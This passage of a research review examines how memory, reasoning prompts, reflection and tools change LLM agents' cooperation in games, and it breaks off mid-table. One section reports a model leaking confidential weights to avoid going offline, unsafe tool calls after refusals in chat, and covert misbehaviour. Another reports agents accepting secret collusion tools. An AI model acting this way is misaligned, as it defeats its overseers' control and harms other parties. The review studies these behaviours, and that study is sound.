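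These results suggest that models acquire much of their sensitivity to memory when developers train them to follow instructions. But the base versions may have responded little to the game at all. In one form of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in 53% to 54% of decisions, however large the benefit of cooperating was. Models that choose almost at random would also respond little to a longer history.

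The declines in *Coopshift* are also smaller than those in the earlier study, where cooperation fell by an average of about 24 points between the same two history lengths across all 28 pairs. *Coopshift* tested new games and new, smaller models, of at most 8 billion parameters, with many more payoff settings.

In both studies, nearly all games were between copies of one model, so changing the history length changed both players' memory, and each player reacted to the other's changed moves. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of memory on a single player from the averages. An agent with a long memory could behave quite differently against a different model or a person.

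### Studies in which memory made little difference

Removing the history of earlier rounds had almost no effect on average cooperation in *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025). Pairs of agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated in 49.0% of decisions with the history and 49.3% without it.

The scaffold gave each agent one of 16 personality types and described it in the prompt. Some descriptions said the agent valued harmony and cooperation, while others stressed efficiency or control. Agents with "feeling" types cooperated in 76.4% of decisions and agents with "thinking" types in 21.7%. Agents that had no personality but could see the history cooperated in 7.4%. Because of the descriptions, the history probably could not change play much. Qiu did not report a run that removed both the personality and the history, which would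 have tested this. The prompt also asked for a one-word answer without an explanation, whereas Liu and colleagues required reasoning in their main experiment.

Individual games can also change while the average stays the same. Without history, the standard deviation of total payoffs in *NetworkGames* rose from 17.6 to 24.2 points. This would happen if one-sided exploitation became more common because victims could not retaliate.

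Comparing only a full history with none can miss an effect of memory. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B contributed in 4.2% of decisions with no history, 46.6% with one visible round, and 5.2% with 80 rounds. Testing only the first and last of these conditions would suggest that memory has little effect.

*DPBench* (2026) found no detectable effect of memory in a coordination problem where five agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash competed for shared resources and could block one another. They became deadlocked in 90% of trials without memory, 85% with a memory of three steps and 90% with a memory of five. Each memory condition had only 20 trials, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. A record of past failures also does not necessarily help agents coordinate.

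When the partner always defects, memory helps protect a player from exploitation. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026), four commercial models from OpenAI and Google played 20 rounds against a program that never cooperated. Up to the fourteenth round, agents with memory cooperated in 16.8% of decisions and agents without it in 34.4%. Cooperating with this program earns 0 points and defecting earns 1, so the agents with memory earned about 0.83 points per round and the others about 0.66. In self-play, by contrast, a lower cooperation rate left both players worse off.

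After the fourteenth round, the scaffold cut some agents' histories to the last three or seven rounds, or deleted the program's defections. Cooperation fell by 4 to 7 points in these conditions and by 5 points when the scaffold left the history alone. Monoli and colleagues interpret this lack of recovery as a sign that the agents were locked into defection. But the shortened histories still showed only defections by the program, so the agents had no reason to cooperate. In the deletion condition, cooperation also fell by 6 points among agents that had no history to delete, so differences of a few points in this experiment may be chance.

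### Summaries in place of transcripts

Two scaffolds can give a model the same history in different forms. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested this in a repeated game where agents choose routes through a road network and congestion slows travel. In equilibrium, no agent can save time by switching routes. One group of agents received the whole conversation so far, including their own earlier answers. Another group received a running summary of the results, typically as a table. Both formats covered every earlier round.

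Agents with the summary played closer to equilibrium. Play also became more stable when agents were shown how much better they could have done in each round, instead of only what they had earned, and when they were not shown the other drivers' choices. A researcher could make the same model look more or less rational by changing the record it sees. But the summary also removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shortening the record.

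*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) tests agents over a series of social encounters. GPT-4o performed best with memory summaries of about 300 words, and worse with 50 or 1,000. Performance also dropped when the summaries left out what had happened, which negotiation strategies the agent had used, or what it knew about the other character. The scores measure success in social tasks, so they do not show whether the agent became more cooperative.

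None of these experiments tested retrieval, in which the scaffold searches a long record and shows the model only the entries that seem relevant. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work, along with selective forgetting. Their results with invented histories suggest that the choice of entries would matter a great deal. Retrieving old betrayals could lower cooperation and retrieving successful rounds could raise it, even from the same record.

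Evidence on the most capable commercial models is scarcer still. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) varied the memory of four such models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in a prisoner's dilemma with apologies. In the "no-memory" condition, the models still saw the outcome of the round just played. In the memory condition, they also saw one earlier round and its apologies. In the terms of *The Memory Curse*, this compares history lengths of 1 and 2, so it does not show how these models would play with 40 or 80 rounds in view.

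## How much do prompted reasoning and reflection change play?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that GPT-4o played a four-player public goods game differently when instructed to reason before answering. The instruction does not change the game, so a player who already understood the game and knew what they wanted would make the same move either way.

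Each of the four players in this game has 100 points and either keeps or contributes all of them. The game doubles the contributions and splits them evenly among the four, so players get back only 50 of the 100 points they contribute. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points, but a player who keeps their points while the other three contribute ends with 250. The prompt set no goal, described a single decision, and described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain.

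When the scaffold prompted GPT-4o only for a choice, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. With five or six steps of written reasoning, the rate fell by about 60%. More steps did not restore it, and with 15 steps GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials.

For chain of thought, the scaffold required GPT-4o to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a list of reasoning steps followed by a conclusion. Li and Shirado set the number of steps, and the scaffold prompted GPT-4o again whenever the list had the wrong length. GPT-4o chose what each step covered. For reflection, the scaffold kept GPT-4o's first answer in the conversation and added, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This made GPT-4o 57.7% less likely to contribute. Rates from 100 trials can only differ by whole percentage points, so the figure must be a relative change, which means about 41%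 of the second answers were contributions.

### Do the reasoning steps steer towards self-interest?

In one five-step chain that Li and Shirado give as an example, GPT-4o clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of cooperating, analysed those of defecting, compared the two, and added a final step, "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The researchers' prompt does not mention self-interest, so GPT-4o supplied that goal itself.

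The best choice depends on the player's goal as well as the payoffs. A player who contributes loses 50 points whatever the others do, but the group's total rises by 100. A model that compares its own outcomes will therefore keep its points, while one that compares group totals will contribute them. The last step in the example thus steers the model towards defection.

We don't know how much of the drop comes from such steps, because Li and Shirado do not report how many chains contained one and did not compare GPT-4o's own steps with a fixed list. A useful test would keep the first four steps and end with either the player's own earnings or the group's. If cooperation recovered when the steps ended with the group's earnings, the goal would explain the drop better than the act of reasoning would.

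A model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its choice, so counting the steps that mention self-interest would not be enough. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GLM 5.3 differed noticeably from other models in whether it gave a certain partner its preferred tasks, but its reasoning did not clearly mention the relevant fact about that partner. The written reasoning was a better guide in most of the study's other settings, where behaviour changed mainly in the replies that mentioned the motive under study.

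The JSON format may also have lowered cooperation, since GPT-4o answered in plain text in the default condition. But cooperation fell almost as far in the reflection condition, which also used plain text and did not require a list of steps, so neither the format nor the list can explain the whole effect.

The reflection prompt may change GPT-4o's answers for reasons other than reflection. It directs attention to outcomes, and asking for a second answer may imply that the first was wrong. GPT-4o also started so close to full cooperation that almost any revised answer would be a defection. Li and Shirado did not test a prompt that only asked for a second answer, or a game in which GPT-4o defects at first. Either test would help separate the effect of reflecting from the effect of being asked twice.

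### Prompted reasoning and reasoning training

In these experiments, the scaffold prompted an existing model to reason without changing its weights. Developers can also train a model to write long reasoning before it answers, which does change the weights. Li and Shirado's second experiment mostly compares models that differ in this training. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials, first without and then with built-in reasoning. It also shows the average gift in the dictator game, where a player divides 100 points with a partner who has no say.

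| Models compared | Weights | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Different | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | Different | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Different | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | Same | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41, 32 |

OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o. Li and Shirado assume that the two share a foundation in training data and algorithms, but any other difference in their training could also have contributed to the gap. The same problem affects *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which traditional models sustained cooperation in a public goods game about as well as people do, while reasoning models often failed to. These studies compare different models, so they do not show how one model's play changes when its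 scaffold asks for reasoning.

Turning on thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet is closer to a change of scaffold, and it reduced cooperation only slightly, by four trials in 100 in the prisoner's dilemma and six in 100 in the public goods game. The average gift in the dictator game fell more clearly, from 41 points to 32. With thinking off, Claude cooperated almost every time in the first two games, which each offered only two options. A moderate shift towards selfishness might therefore have shown up only in the dictator game, where Claude could give a little less.

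Switching on a model's thinking mode differs from instructing it to reason. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the software turns thinking off by starting the model's reply with an empty reasoning block, after which the model writes its answer. Both modes use the same weights, but Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, and the smaller models inherited both modes from them. The switch therefore selects between two trained behaviours, which may differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

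*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), based mainly on older models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, found that models with a reasoning switch do not fully separate the two modes. If some reasoning continues with the switch off, comparing the modes will understate the effect of reasoning.

This may be partly why Affonso found differences of no more than two percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. His scaffold also collected the visible text that models wrote while deciding, even from versions without built-in reasoning. So he was probably comparing more reasoning with less, whereas Li and Shirado's first experiment compared several steps of reasoning with a direct choice.

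Tewolde and colleagues separated the two conditions more strictly by telling the non-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash to give its decision without any explanation. Both versions still defected in one-shot games. In repeated games, the version without reasoning scored 0.65 and the one with reasoning 0.63, on a scale from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation. Reasoning may have made so little difference because the prompt told both versions to maximise their own points. This instruction already supplied the goal that GPT-4o introduced in its own reasoning steps, and cooperation in the one-shot games was too rare for reasoning to reduce it much.

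### A game in which reflection helped

Reflection had opposite effects on two models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Each round of the paper's donation game pairs a donor with a recipient, and agents alternate between the two roles. The donor can give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. Two agents never meet twice, so the recipient cannot return the favour, but it posts a public message about what the donor did.

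An agent can gain from giving only through its reputation. Suppose that donors give to anyone without a reported defection and refuse everyone else. An agent that always gives loses c points in one round, gains b points in the next, and continues to alternate. If a point in the next round is worth γ times as much as a point now, this stream is worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²). A defector receives nothing from then on, so giving is worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. The prompt set γ at 0.99, stated that the game had no end, and instructed the agents to maximise their own long-term points.

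After each encounter, the reflection module has the agent review its past experience and the public messages and write down how best to pursue its goal. The scaffold stores this text in the agent's memory, along with the agent's observations, the donor's move, the message about it and the points earned. Later prompts include this memory. To test the module, Zhu and colleagues also ran agents that acted only on their current observations and the public messages. The table shows the percentage of donors who gave, averaged over five runs.

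| Model | With reflection module | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 97 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 94 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 98 |

A donor that considers only the current round will see giving as a loss. Any return comes later, from other agents, and only if they read the messages and act on them. A stored reflection can record this link between giving and later returns, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again every round. That could explain why Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B gave only when they had the module.

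Zhu and colleagues conclude that only weaker reasoners need the module. The results for o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 (with thinking on) fit this conclusion, but those for the chat models do not. Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite all gave at least 98% of the time without the module. Some of them may give even without a strategic reason. GPT-4o Mini gave in every round even when the researchers lowered γ to 0.1, where giving is no longer in a player's interest.

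Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave less often with the module. In the reflections that Zhu and colleagues examined, agents that refused to give were focusing on immediate payoffs and overlooking reputation. A scaffold that stores such a conclusion may carry the mistake into later rounds, just as it can carry a good argument. But the evidence for this model is weak, because its giving rate with the module had a standard error of 22 percentage points.

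The test also does not show which part of the module mattered. Agents without it seem to have lost their private record of moves and earnings as well as their reflections. The published algorithm has an agent act before it writes its first reflection, so stored reflections cannot influence the first donation. Yet Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B never gave without the module, even in the first round. So either they also defected at first with the module and changed course later, or the researchers removed more than the stored text, such as the instruction to reflect before deciding.

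The scaffold's instructions about what to reason about can also matter. The prompts in the main experiments included brief notes on finding an equilibrium, which told agents to check whether a single deviation would bring a higher payoff. Zhu and colleagues found no significant effect when they removed these notes, but some models changed considerably. In a version that replaced the donation with a prisoner's dilemma, removing the notes lowered Kimi-K2's cooperation from 70% to 14% and raised DeepSeek-V3.1's, with thinking off, from 68% to 85%.

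Most agents with a reflection step have not been compared with the same agents without it. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), three small open models drafted, criticised and revised a plan every five rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the scaffold showed them the latest plan before each move. Without competition between groups, Qwen3 14B cooperated in 22% of decisions, Phi-4 in 21% and Cogito 14B in 50%. Every condition included the planning step, so we can't tell whether it raised, lowered or didn't change these rates.

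### When reasoning lowers cooperation and when it raises it

Reasoning tends to lower cooperation when a model cooperates by default in a game where defection pays. It tends to raise cooperation when cooperating pays off only in later rounds that the model would otherwise overlook. The clearest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with its thinking mode off and on at three values of γ.

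| Value of a point in the next round (γ) | Can giving pay? | Gave with thinking off | Gave with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 27% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 90% | 80% |
| 0.99 | Yes | 94% | 100% |

With thinking on, the model's choice to give depended more on whether giving could benefit it. At γ = 0.1, it reasoned that it would lose less from losing its reputation than it would gain by refusing. The result at γ = 0.5 runs slightly against this pattern, but only by about one standard error. In the prisoner's dilemma version with γ = 0.99, turning thinking on raised cooperation from 68% to 100%.

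In a different game, reasoning moved GPT-4o in the other direction, toward more cooperation. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) studied the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral letters for the actions. GPT-4o cooperated in 75% of runs when it gave only its move and in 95% when it reasoned first. With the letters swapped, the rates were 70% and 100%. Each condition had only 20 runs, so the differences are four and six runs.

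The instructions may have contributed to the contrast with Li and Shirado's result. Ong asked the models to think step by step, use theory of mind (reasoning about what others think) and plan ahead. Planning ahead draws attention to later rounds, where cooperation can bring benefits. But Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, cooperated less with reasoning. Its cooperation rate fell from 100% to 89% under one assignment of the letters and from 90% to 75% under the other.

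Reasoning can also lower cooperation by mistake. Another of Ong's conditions swapped the payoffs of "cooperate" and "defect", so that both players did better if both chose "defect". GPT-4o chose "defect" in 70% of runs without reasoning and 35% with it. When it reasoned, it identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma and then relied partly on the usual payoffs instead of those in the prompt.

Reasoning can reduce cooperation even in repeated games. In Liu and colleagues' repeated public goods game, Mistral-7B always contributed without chain of thought, but only about half the time with it. Whether reasoning makes a model more cooperative therefore depends on what the model concludes about the game. That conclusion can follow from the payoffs, a goal the model adds itself, a hint in the instructions or a misreading of the rules.

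## How much do tools and the form of action change play?

A scaffold that prompts a model to reason leaves the reasoning to the model, but one with tools can do part of it. If the tool is a solver, a program that computes an equilibrium of the game, the solver can even supply the move.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) built such a system for two-player poker, called ToolPoker, and tested it in Limit Texas Hold'em and in Leduc Hold'em, a much smaller game with a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. In Leduc, each player receives one private card and bets, then a shared card appears and the players bet again. A pair beats any high card.

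Poker players can't see each other's cards, so an equilibrium strategy has to be partly random. A player who bet only with a king would reveal the card by betting. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if the first seat is worth v chips per game in equilibrium, the second is worth −v. A player who follows the equilibrium and alternates seats therefore can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

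The solver finds such a strategy by playing against itself. It calculates how much more each action would have earned than its current strategy, adds up these differences (called regrets) over many games, and chooses actions with high regrets more often. Its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

ToolPoker uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. On each turn, the model starts to reason, then sends a description of the game to the solver. The solver returns a recommended action, the chance of winning and the hands each player is likely to hold. The model continues reasoning with this information, then states its move.

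The table shows the chips that three versions of Qwen2.5-7B won or lost in 100 games against each opponent. The averages cover four opponents, one of which is an equilibrium solver.

| Version | Leduc, average | Leduc, against solver | Texas, average | Texas, against solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training, no solver | −73.0 | −68.5 | −121.6 | −101.0 |
| Added training, no solver during play | −44.8 | −34.0 | −77.7 | −70.2 |
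| ToolPoker (added training and solver) | +6.9 | −3.0 | +45.0 | −5.0 |

For the second version in Leduc, the paper prints an average of −40.5, but the four results behind it average −44.8.

### How much of the improvement comes from the solver?

Training without a solver improved the Leduc average by about 28 chips, and ToolPoker added another 52. We can't attribute all of the second gain to the solver, because ToolPoker was also trained differently. Both versions first learned from about 5,000 examples of expert reasoning, which for ToolPoker included calls to the solver. Further training rewarded the solver-free version according to the regret of each action. ToolPoker instead received a point for matching the solver's move and lost a point for any other move, with smaller rewards for a correct format and successful tool calls.

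Dai and colleagues also trained a version that had the solver and was rewarded for calling it successfully, but not for matching its move. Access to the solver helped little without training to follow its answer. Against three of the Leduc opponents, this version lost 61.7 chips on average, compared with 66.3 for the untrained model, while the full ToolPoker won 3.2.

The solver still seems necessary for play near equilibrium. ReTool, an earlier method for training models to use tools, averaged +0.5 chips in Leduc with the same solver and base model. ReTool and ToolPoker therefore both at least broke even with a solver, and none of the solver-free versions came close. But the comparisons above all change the weights as well, so they do not show how one fixed model plays in two scaffolds. Running ToolPoker's trained weights with the solver switched off would be a cleaner test.

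### The same models with and without a deduction tool

In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026) changed the scaffold but not the weights. They had three copies of GPT-4o-mini and three of Gemini 2.5 Flash play the board game Clue. The game hides one suspect, one weapon and one room, and deals the other 18 cards to the six players. On each turn, a player suggests a combination, and another player who holds any of the suggested cards must privately show them one. The first player to name the hidden combination in an accusation wins, although in this version the others may keep playing and make their own accusations.

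The tool is a table of every card and every place it could be, with each cell marked yes, no or maybe. If a player can't disprove a suggestion, the tool marks all three suggested cards "no" for that player. If a player shows someone else a card, the tool records that the player holds at least one of the three. Once only one suspect, one weapon and one room remain possible, the tool reports the solution. The scaffold runs the tool on every turn and pastes the result into the prompt, so the models don't have to decide when to use it.

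Ansell and Toney-Wails ran six games without the table, six in which every player had it, and six in which one copy of each model had it. The results below show the average share of the three hidden cards that players named correctly.

| Model | Nobody has the table | Everyone has it | Mixed game, player without it | Mixed game, player with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
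| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

In the six games where nobody had the table, no player found the full solution. In the six where everyone had it, 34 of 36 players did. The improvement is far too large to be chance, even with so few games, but the table did most of the deduction. It had given 33 of the 36 players the complete solution before the game ended.

Players without the table also did much better in mixed games, although their prompts had not changed. Ansell and Toney-Wails suggest that players with the table made more informative suggestions, which helped everyone. The game also continued after the winner's accusation, so the remaining players may have learned from it. Either way, a tool given to one agent can change the results of others, so an experiment that compares players within the same game could miss much of the tool's effect.

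Even with the table, the models were slow to accuse. In a race, a player who is certain of the solution gains nothing by waiting and may lose to another player. When everyone had the table, an average of 11.1 turns passed between the table showing a GPT-4o-mini player the solution and the winning accusation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was 8.2 turns. A round has six turns, so many players passed up at least one chance to win. The prompt included an instruction to treat the table as authoritative, but none to accuse as soon as it showed a solution.

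### Who plays when a solver chooses?

When ToolPoker works as intended, the solver computes the move and the model repeats it. Any other model that repeated it as reliably would play equally well. The near-equilibrium results are therefore good evidence of how well the whole system plays, but weak evidence that Qwen2.5-7B understands poker.

The model still contributes, because it has to describe the game correctly, call the solver and follow its answer. Dai and colleagues found that the model sometimes misdescribed the cards and sometimes played a different move after receiving the right one.

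Relying on a solver could itself be a sign of good judgement, just as it is sensible to use a calculator to compare two loans. ToolPoker's training examples showed the model how to call the solver, and its rewards favoured copying the answer, so a model that chose to consult a solver without such training would give better evidence of judgement. Researchers could also secretly replace the solver with one that recommends bad moves. A model that noticed the problem would be showing some understanding of its own, while one that followed the recommendations anyway would be executing the tool's strategy.

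Equilibrium play also isn't always the most profitable. Against one of the learning programs in Texas Hold'em, OpenAI's o4-mini won 111 chips without a solver, while ToolPoker won 63. But o4-mini lost 105 chips to another program that ToolPoker beat. Luck affects totals over 100 games, but such results are consistent with theory, because an equilibrium strategy protects against every opponent and doesn't try to exploit the mistakes of a particular one.

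In a social dilemma, the choice of solver would matter even more. For a single prisoner's dilemma, a solver that looks for an equilibrium would return defection, and one that maximises the players' combined points would return cooperation. A model that followed its solver would therefore look selfish or generous depending on which one its developer had installed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players, constant defection and grim trigger can both be equilibria, so the solver's designer would also have to choose between them. This problem doesn't arise in two-player poker, because a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Success with a poker solver therefore doesn't show whether tools would make a model more cooperative.

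### Do tools change how models treat other players?

The closest test is *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026). The study gave pairs of agents a secret advantage in two four-player games and compared the results with games without it. The two tools used to give this advantage were a private message channel and a secret hint about strategy. The players ran on four small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

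In Liar's Bar, a player puts cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. With the private channel, the colluding players' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. They bluffed only slightly more often than before. In 73.7% of their messages they agreed not to challenge each other, and in 79.6% they revealed their cards.

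In Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and they can briefly freeze a neighbour. After a pair received either tool, the channel or the hint, the other players almost stopped cleaning and freezing, and their scores levelled off while the pair kept earning. Zeng and Rudzicz's measure of equality, where 1 means equal scores, fell from 0.94 without tools to 0.67 with the channel and 0.79 with the hint.

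The colluding players became more cooperative towards their partner and more exploitative towards everyone else, so a single cooperation rate would describe them badly. The hint is weak evidence of what the models would choose to do, because in Liar's Bar it included an instruction not to challenge their partner. The models chose what to write in the channel, although it was offered to them as a secret and unfair advantage. Both tools also changed the game. A player who knows a partner's cards has information and strategies that other players lack, so its behaviour could change even if its disposition stayed the same.

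Agents could refuse the tools, and Zeng and Rudzicz tested that choice separately in twelve models. Ten accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, even when the tools were described as unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused tools described as unfair, but when the description was neutral, it accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint every time when its prompt told it to maximise survival and points, but only 14% of the time without that goal. So a model's willingness to use a tool against others also depends on text the scaffold supplies.

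No published experiment appears to have tested a calculator or solver in a social dilemma while keeping the weights and the players' information the same, so the effect of better calculation on cooperation and exploitation remains unknown. Zeng and Rudzicz offered some agents an analysis tool that was open to all players, but only to see whether those agents would accept it.

### Choosing a move or writing a program

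Some researchers turn a model's written strategy into a program that plays the game, instead of asking the model for a move each round. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) uses such programs in 1,000-round prisoner's dilemmas, and in some matches each move has a 10% chance of being reversed.

A plan written in advance has to allow for such accidents. Suppose a program plays grim trigger against a partner who always tries to cooperate. The chance that the partner gets through ten rounds without an accidental defection is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, an accident makes the program defect permanently. A model choosing round by round could decide to forgive the accident, but a program can do so only if its author included a rule for it. The same model might therefore look harsher when it writes programs than when it chooses each move, even if its preferences are the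 same.

Programs can also give players new information. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Kimi-K2 writes a new program for every ten rounds and can first read the opponent's previous program. A player can therefore see how the opponent would have retaliated against a defection, even if none occurred. To isolate the effect of writing programs, researchers would have to hide the code and have the same model play the same opponents both through programs and round by round.

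### Tool calls and harmful conduct

The evidence on tool calls as a form of action concerns harmful conduct outside games. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave a model a goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful. In one case, the model could avoid ten minutes offline by sending confidential model weights to an outsider. All the results come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

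In 94 such scenarios, the model either described its next action in a sentence or issued it as a tool call. A second model judged each response. It counted a case as resolved if the first model chose the harmful action, or refused it and accepted the loss of the goal. If the first model escalated the decision or found a harmless alternative, the case counted as unresolved. Harmful actions made up 52.1% of resolved cases with free text and 84.9% with tool calls. As a share of all responses, they rose from 47.8% to 73.8%.

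The scenarios were the same in both conditions, but the instructions differed in more than the form of the answer. In the published example, the free-text prompt invites the model to "explicitly refuse or escalate", while the tool prompt does not. To refuse there, the model has to pick a general tool for finishing the task and set its status to "declined". The tool prompt also lists the identifiers needed for the harmful action. Some of the increase may therefore come from the tool prompt making refusal less obvious and the harmful action easier.

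Another of Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments supports this explanation. The model first answered whether it would take the harmful action, then chose between two equally prominent tools, one for acting and one for declining. Its tool calls were harmful 2.8% of the time when the researchers inserted a refusal as its first answer, and 98.5% of the time when they inserted the harmful answer. Using tools did not make the model more likely to act harmfully here, although it may just have stayed consistent with the answer already in its record.

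Adding more of an agent's usual surroundings had the opposite effect. The researchers placed the same conflicts in a simulated mailbox with tools for reading and sending messages. The model acted harmfully in 45.3% of runs when the prompt named the harmful action, in 25.4% when the model had to infer it from open messages, and in 2.8% when it also had to find the messages. In 84% of runs in the last condition, the model never resolved the conflict, which mostly explains the low rate. That rate is therefore little evidence of whether the model would have refused to act harmfully.

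A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. With tools available, each model made unsafe tool calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests it refused in chat. The tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, so tool access was not the only difference between the two conditions.

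This measure counts only changes from a refusal to a harmful action. Across all harmful requests, Command R 7B failed to refuse 33% of them in chat but made unsafe calls in only 11% of cases with tools. Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 7B also made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. The rates aren't fully comparable, because failing to refuse a harmful request isn't the same as helping with it, but they aren't evidence that tools make every model more harmful.

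*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared text and tool calls within the same interaction. All six models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes refused in words after attempting a forbidden call. The researchers scored the text only after the tool calls had ended, so some models may have fetched private data and then declined to share it. A game-playing agent could similarly promise to cooperate in a message but defect through a tool, and a study that read only the messages would miss the defection.

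Taking a tool away can also greatly change how an agent behaves. Hopman and colleagues (2026) studied covert misbehaviour in agents whose prompts encouraged them to be strongly goal-directed. Removing a single tool cut the rate of misbehaviour from 59% to 3% according to the paper's abstract, or to 7% according to the researchers' own post about it. The tool may have provided a means of misbehaving or a cue that suggested it, and the drop does not show which. The high starting rate also depended on prompts written to produce it. With prompts from real scaffolds, the agents rarely misbehaved.

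## Do scaffolds shift all models alike or change their order?

Memory, prompted reasoning and tools can each change a model's play by tens of percentage points, so a cooperation rate from one scaffold is a poor guide to the rate in another. A comparison between two models can still hold if changing the scaffold affects both models equally. The invented cooperation rates below show one case where the comparison holds and one where it doesn't.

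| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| A minus B | +20 points | +20 points | −20 points |

Both models cooperate 20 percentage points less in scaffold 2 than in scaffold 1. The claim "model A cooperates 70% of the time" is therefore false in scaffold 2, but model A still cooperates more than model B by the same margin. In scaffold 3, model A cooperates less than in scaffold 1 and model B cooperates more, so model B now cooperates more than model A. The average of the two models is the same in scaffolds 1 and 3, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that changing the scaffold had no effect.

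Statisticians write the rate of model m in scaffold s as μ + a(m) + b(s) + c(m,s). Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is the model's main effect, and b(s) is the scaffold's main effect. The model-by-scaffold interaction, c(m,s), is the part of a scaffold's effect that differs from model to model. Subtracting model B's rate from model A's in the same scaffold removes μ and b(s), leaving a(A) − a(B) + c(A,s) − c(B,s).

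A scaffold's main effect shifts all models equally, so it cannot change their order, however large it is. An interaction shifts some models more than others, and it can change the order only if it outweighs the average difference between the models. A small interaction can therefore reorder models with similar rates.

### Six models on four safety benchmarks

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured both kinds of effect in 60,112 scored evaluations. The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each answered nearly the same questions directly and in three scaffolds:

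- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It had a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of its own prompt, and it used a tool in about a quarter of the runs.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results.

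The questions came from four benchmarks. Three test for social bias, common misconceptions, and sycophancy, and the fourth tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The sycophancy questions describe a user with certain opinions and ask for the model's view. An answer counts as safe if it does not simply agree with the user.

Across all models and benchmarks, an average of 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in ReAct and 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. In map-reduce, the rate fell by 7.3 points to 68.6%. Without Opus, the drop was 5.6 points, so the average effect of a scaffold depends on which models a study includes.

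The sycophancy results show how much variation an average can hide. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini because those questions were mistakenly given to a different Gemini model.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
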